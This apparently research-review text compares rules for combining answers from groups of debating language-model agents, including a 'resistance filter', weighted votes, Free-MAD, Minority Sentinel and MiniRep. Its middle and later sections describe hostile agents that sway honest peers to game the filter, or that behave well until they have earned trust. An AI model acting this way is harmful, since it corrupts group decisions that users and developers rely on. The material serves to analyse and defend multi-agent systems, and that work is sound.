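When agents give numerical answers, two agents have equal support if they start equally far from their peers' value. The program can sort agents into bands by this distance and compare each agent's excess weight with the usual excess weight in its band. An agent that starts almost exactly at its peers' value still has no usable weight. A neutral choice is to count it as a fraction of an agent, equal to the share of the other agents that the filter keeps.

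### Measuring resistance in multiple-choice answers

An agent choosing between fixed options can't move partway toward a peer's answer, so the program has to repeat steps 2 and 3 and count how often the agent switches. The excess adoption is the share of runs in which the agent switches to a peer's answer after seeing it, minus the share in which it switches to one of those answers without seeing them.

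Equal support is harder to arrange here. If three agents choose A and two choose B, every A agent has two allies and every B agent has one, so comparing the two groups on that question alone would be unfair. The program needs reference rates from earlier questions, giving the average excess adoption of agents with no ally, one ally, and so on. Calculating these rates doesn't require knowing the right answers either, but they do have to come from similar questions and the same model, because models differ in how readily they abandon answers. On school mathematics, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that the strongest and weakest of three models abandoned right answers far less often than the third.

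Suppose the usual excess adoption is 0.25 for agents with two allies and 0.40 for agents with one:

| Answer | Allies | Excess adoption | Usual for that support | Does the filter keep this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | yes |
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | yes |

B wins by two votes to one, because both B agents resisted their peers more than agents in their position usually do. A single threshold of 0.25 for all agents would have kept only one agent, and the program would have fallen back on the initial majority for A.

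Such small differences take many runs to measure. If an agent gives a peer's answer in 40 per cent of runs with peers and 10 per cent of runs alone, its excess adoption is 0.30. With ten runs of each prompt, the standard error of that figure is about 0.18, which is larger than any difference in the table. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 130 runs of each prompt.

The token counts that Hao and colleagues report show how many tokens this would take. Five initial answers took 3,500 tokens per question. When the agents disagreed, which happened on a fifth of questions, they were asked again. Asking them alone raised the average to 4,469 tokens, and showing them their peers' answers instead raised it to 4,522. A filter needs both, so a single run of each would take about 5,500 tokens, 57 per cent more than a plain vote. With 130 runs of each, the average would be about 262,000 tokens, as many as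 some 375 initial answers take. A practical filter for multiple choice would therefore have to accept very noisy measurements, or use the probabilities a model assigns to each option where the developer can read them.

### What no selection can recover

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that changing the weights in a vote can make any agent's answer win, but can't produce an answer that no agent gave. This limit applies to the filter even with perfect measurements, because the filter is a vote with weights of 1 and 0. When the answers are numbers, its result always lies between the lowest and highest initial estimates.

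Keeping each agent's probabilities for all the options avoids this limit. If one agent gives 50 per cent to A, another gives 50 per cent to B and a third gives 50 per cent to C, but all three give 40 per cent to D, then D has the highest average although no agent chose it.

Another approach is to start with more varied answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a method that draws ten answers from a model and picks five, including as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five from 79 to 91 per cent. But the method represents rare answers as much as common ones, so a simple count of the five is less informative.

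### When followers are right and resisters are wrong

Suppose five agents answer A, A, A, B and C, and B is right. After reading the B agent's argument, two of the A agents switch to B, while the C agent switches to A. The revised vote is three to two for B. Only two agents kept their answers, one for A and one for B, so the resisters tie. The program then falls back on the whole group's initial answers and returns the wrong answer, A.

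Adjusting for peer support doesn't fix the filter here. The two A agents still count as followers because they gave way despite having two allies, which is unusual. The C agent had no ally, and most agents in that position give way. If the filter keeps the C agent's initial answer for that reason, the result is a three-way tie.

A lone right agent seldom persuades this many others. Hao and colleagues built sets of four peer answers with a known number of right ones. GPT-4o's final answer was right 14.0 per cent of the time when one peer was right, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. But over many questions, the corrections a filter prevents could still cancel its whole benefit. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning turned 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. A filter would have to prevent the new errors without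 also preventing the corrections.

Asking the agents to agree can leave the filter with no resisters to keep. In the chat-room experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, almost every group reached consensus on the number of disks, and agents then mostly kept to what they had agreed. If every agent adopts the agreed number, the program falls back on the initial estimates, which were less accurate than the consensus. An agent that started near the agreed number may still look like a resister, because it barely had to change its estimate. The developer should therefore measure resistance before any discussion, by showing each agent its peers' answers once without asking for agreement.

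The filter is most dangerous when an agent is faulty or hostile. An agent that gives the same answer whatever it reads always passes, and the no-peer control doesn't catch it because the agent doesn't change its answer there either. Suppose nine of ten agents estimate a quantity correctly and the tenth always answers ten times too high. The geometric mean of all ten answers is 26 per cent too high. If the filter keeps only the faulty agent and two others, the mean is 115 per cent too high.

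A hostile agent can also persuade honest agents to change their answers, so that the filter excludes their votes and keeps the hostile agent's. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had to make a group's final decision became less accurate as it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments. Taking the median of the resisters' answers limits the damage when one of three resisters is bad, but not when two are.

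### Weighting agents without a second round

A plain vote or median of the initial answers gives every agent an equal say, but it has none of the other weaknesses and requires nothing extra. Choi and colleagues found that it accounts for most of the gains people attribute to debate. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that it is also the best possible rule when all agents are equally accurate and err independently. Fixed weights therefore can't be expected to help in a clone group. Only a signal that changes from question to question could help, and resistance is a candidate.

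Different models have different accuracies, and a weighted vote can use them. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, and the models err independently, its best weight is

weight = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

With four options, a model that guesses at random gets a weight of 0, one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 1.5, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time gets 3.3. One 90 per cent model can therefore outvote two 60 per cent models.

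Ai and colleagues estimate these accuracies without knowing the right answers, using how often the models agree over many questions. They combined GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. On a general-knowledge exam, the weighted vote was right 90.4 per cent of the time and the plain vote 89.3 per cent. The gains on two other datasets were 1.5 and 0.5 points. The best single model beat both votes on the exam, at 91.0 per cent, but picking it out would have required the right answers.

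The "surprisingly popular" rule, which researchers developed for people, is also meant to find a well-informed minority, like the resistance filter. Everyone answers and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that got more votes than predicted. If 60 per cent say yes but people had predicted 75 per cent, the rule picks no, which got 40 per cent instead of the predicted 25. It works when those who know the truth also know that most people get it wrong.

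With AI models, the prediction-based rule seems to do worse than counting votes. Ai and colleagues calculated the models' predictions from their past answers instead of asking for them. In a simulation of four models with accuracies from 60 to 90 per cent and two options per question, the rule was right 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent for counting votes. An inverse version, which uses the predictions the models would have made had they given other answers, reached 90.5 per cent, close to the best possible 91.4.

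An example shows why the inverse version does better. Suppose two models are always right, two others answer by coin flip, and both flips give the wrong answer, so the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule picks the wrong answer because it discounts the predictable agreement between the two good models. The inverse version gives predictable agreement more weight, so it picks the right answer.

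But copies of one model also agree predictably, including when they are wrong. On exam questions where at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer, the inverse rule was right only 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for the vote and 24.8 per cent for the estimated weights. The resistance filter is meant for shared errors, so these questions would be a good test of it.

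### Other uses of a second answer

Dropping the agents that change their answers when asked again alone would take less computation than measuring resistance. Because no agent sees its peers' answers, agents can't adopt a consensus, and the size of the majority can't affect who stays. In the GPT-4o experiment, this step by itself accounts for more than half of the accuracy gain from keeping only the agents that neither changed their answers when alone nor followed a peer.

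A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes a system that compares two separate answers from a model before deciding how to continue. It treats their agreement as evidence of stability, not correctness. Requiring more than two answers to agree made the check miss more correct answers.

No published study has tested a vote among only the stable agents. A vote on every agent's second answer is a strong alternative, since it performed as well as a full debate while using fewer resources in the experiment by Hao and colleagues.

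*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats switching in the opposite way to the resistance filter. It scores every answer that appears during a debate and counts a switch as evidence for the new answer. In one version, the prompt warns agents that some peers may be adversarial and tells them to change their answer only if it is clearly wrong, which should make a switch more informative. The table shows what an agent that starts with A contributes under each rule after one round of debate.

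| Rule | If the agent keeps A | If it switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on initial answers | 1 for A | 1 for A |
| Resistance filter | 1 for A | nothing |
| Vote on revised answers | 1 for A | 1 for B |
| Free-MAD | 30 for A | 7.5 for A, 15 for B |

In the example with initial answers A, A, A, B and C, Free-MAD gives A and B 60 points each, so it would have to choose between them at random. That is better than the initial vote, which picks the wrong answer, A, but worse than the revised vote.

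Across eight benchmarks, Free-MAD scored 64.4 per cent after one round with the cautious prompt, compared with 55.7 per cent for a vote on the last round's answers. With an ordinary debate prompt, the figures were 61.4 and 54.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from the scoring rather than from telling agents to resist. On logic and knowledge questions, the ordinary prompt did better than the cautious one.

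These numbers come from groups that combined a weak model, Qwen1.5-7B, with a much stronger one, such as Qwen2.5-72B. A switch in such a group probably often means that the weak model has read the strong one's answer, which would make switching unusually good evidence. Among equally capable models, switching could be much weaker evidence. Cui and colleagues also compared their scoring with votes on the last round, but a vote on the initial answers might have been harder to beat.

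### Weighting by confidence

Filtering the Zurich students by stated confidence did not help, but AI models' confidence can be somewhat useful. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small test in which GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, choosing the answer with the highest total confidence worked better than choosing the most frequent answer. The paper recommends checking this on the intended task before relying on it.

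*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses agents' confidence during the debate. Its theory starts from the tally model of debate, in which the average belief in the right answer doesn't change. If agents add more tallies for confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, that average rises.

Suppose three agents each start with three tallies for the right answer and two for a wrong one. If each right answer adds 1.5 tallies because it is given more confidently, and each wrong one adds 1, the agents' average belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.64 after one exchange. If the wrong answers are the more confident ones and the weights are reversed, it drops to 0.56. The method therefore helps only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right.

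Untrained models often don't meet that condition, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state how likely they were to be right and to take account of their peers' ratings. Across six benchmarks, debate among the trained models averaged 75.5 per cent accuracy for Qwen and 70.9 per cent for Llama, compared with 74.3 and 68.5 per cent for a plain vote. Some of this gain may come from the training rather than the exchange of confidence. With varied starting answers, Llama reached 70.0 per cent after similar training without a reward for accurate confidence, and 70.8 per cent with that reward.

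### Learning from questions with known answers

A developer who has records of earlier debates can train a program to learn which signs suggest that the majority is wrong. For *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise when the dissenter was right, using 22 features of the debate, including whether the dissenter had kept its position throughout.

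The classifier overturned the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o, asked to judge the same debates, overturned 164 majorities and was wrong more often than right, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 points, according to He and colleagues. They counted the majority as right whenever the dissenter was wrong, but both sides were probably wrong on some questions, so the real loss may be smaller, though it would still be large.

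An agent's resistance to its peers can be misleading. In six of the nine mistaken reversals, the majority was right but the dissenter behaved like one with a good case, for example by holding its position or adding new arguments. GPT-4o-mini, which had been prompted to resist conformity, was the dissenter in six of the nine.

The gain is also somewhat uncertain. He et al. chose a separate cut-off for each of six datasets, one of which had only 33 split questions. With a single cut-off for all six datasets, the best gain was 1.1 points.

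*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses past debates to change how much agents influence each other during a new one. Each agent looks up similar debates whose outcome is known and checks how often a peer was right when it took a similar position. The program then labels that peer's message as high or low confidence, or leaves it unlabelled if the record is unclear. Such labels can plausibly work, because Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record affected models' preferences more than its professional status did.

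Unlike prompts that tell agents to hold firm, these labels sometimes reduced bad switches and increased good ones at the same time. Jin and colleagues looked at questions that most copies of Qwen2.5-7B had first answered wrongly. On hard mathematics problems, the labels cut the rate at which right agents switched to a wrong answer from 29 to 22 per cent, and raised the rate at which wrong agents switched to the right one from 10 to 13 per cent. On engineering questions, bad switches fell from 41 to 26 per cent, while good ones hardly changed.

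Across four benchmarks, the full method beat a vote among separate answers by 1.4, 2.9 and 7.4 points for three small models. Most of the largest gain came from debate itself, which alone put that model 6.5 points ahead of the vote. The method requires records of how past debates turned out, and a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce the errors it is meant to correct.

A track record could also reveal that an agent is stubborn and usually wrong, but a hostile agent can behave well until it has earned trust. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines each agent's reputation with a small language model's check of its current answer. It also caps the total influence of agents built on the same model, and keeps seven of the ten agents for the final decision. This makes it a filter too, but it selects agents by apparent quality instead of resistance to their peers.

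On competition mathematics without an attack, MiniRep was right 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for a plain majority vote, the best of seven other rules. With three hostile agents, MiniRep scored 62.0 per cent and the best alternative scored 54.4 per cent. On programming without an attack, MiniRep did slightly worse than a majority vote, and results on classifying emotions were mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests without any debate, so they measured how well the rule resists bad answers but not how well it corrects herding.

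Any weights based on past performance can be inaccurate if the models already knew the answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. Learned weights beat every individual model and the classical averages. But the large models' apparent lead over small ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent on questions settled after all the models' training data ended. Weights learned from the older questions would have given the large models too much influence.

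### How the rules compare

The gains below come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the rules, but they show what each rule requires to achieve its gain.

| Rule | Information it needs | Reported result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote or median | initial answers | the baseline | none |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | a second answer | +1.1 points over the vote | 28% more tokens |
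| Weights estimated from agreement | many questions answered by the same models | +0.5 to +1.5 points over the vote | seconds of computing |
| Free-MAD | every answer in the debate | +7 to +9 points over a last-round vote | one round of debate |
| Confidence-weighted debate | training questions with known answers | +1.3 and +2.5 points over the vote | training and several rounds |
| Minority Sentinel | split debates with known answers | +1.7 points over the last-round vote | two rounds, plus an AI model to assess the arguments |
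| Remember and Reweight | outcomes of past debates | +1.4 to +7.4 points over the vote | three rounds and a memory search |
| MiniRep | track records and a checking model | +7.5 points on mathematics, mixed elsewhere | a check of every answer |
| Resistance filter | a second answer with peers and one without | untested | at least 57% more tokens |

None of these studies tested its rule against a resistance filter. Minority Sentinel comes closest, because its 22 features include the dissenter's persistence. But the feature that best separated right dissenters from wrong ones was the gap between the two sides' scores for quality of argument. Even that feature raised accuracy by only 0.2 points when used alone.
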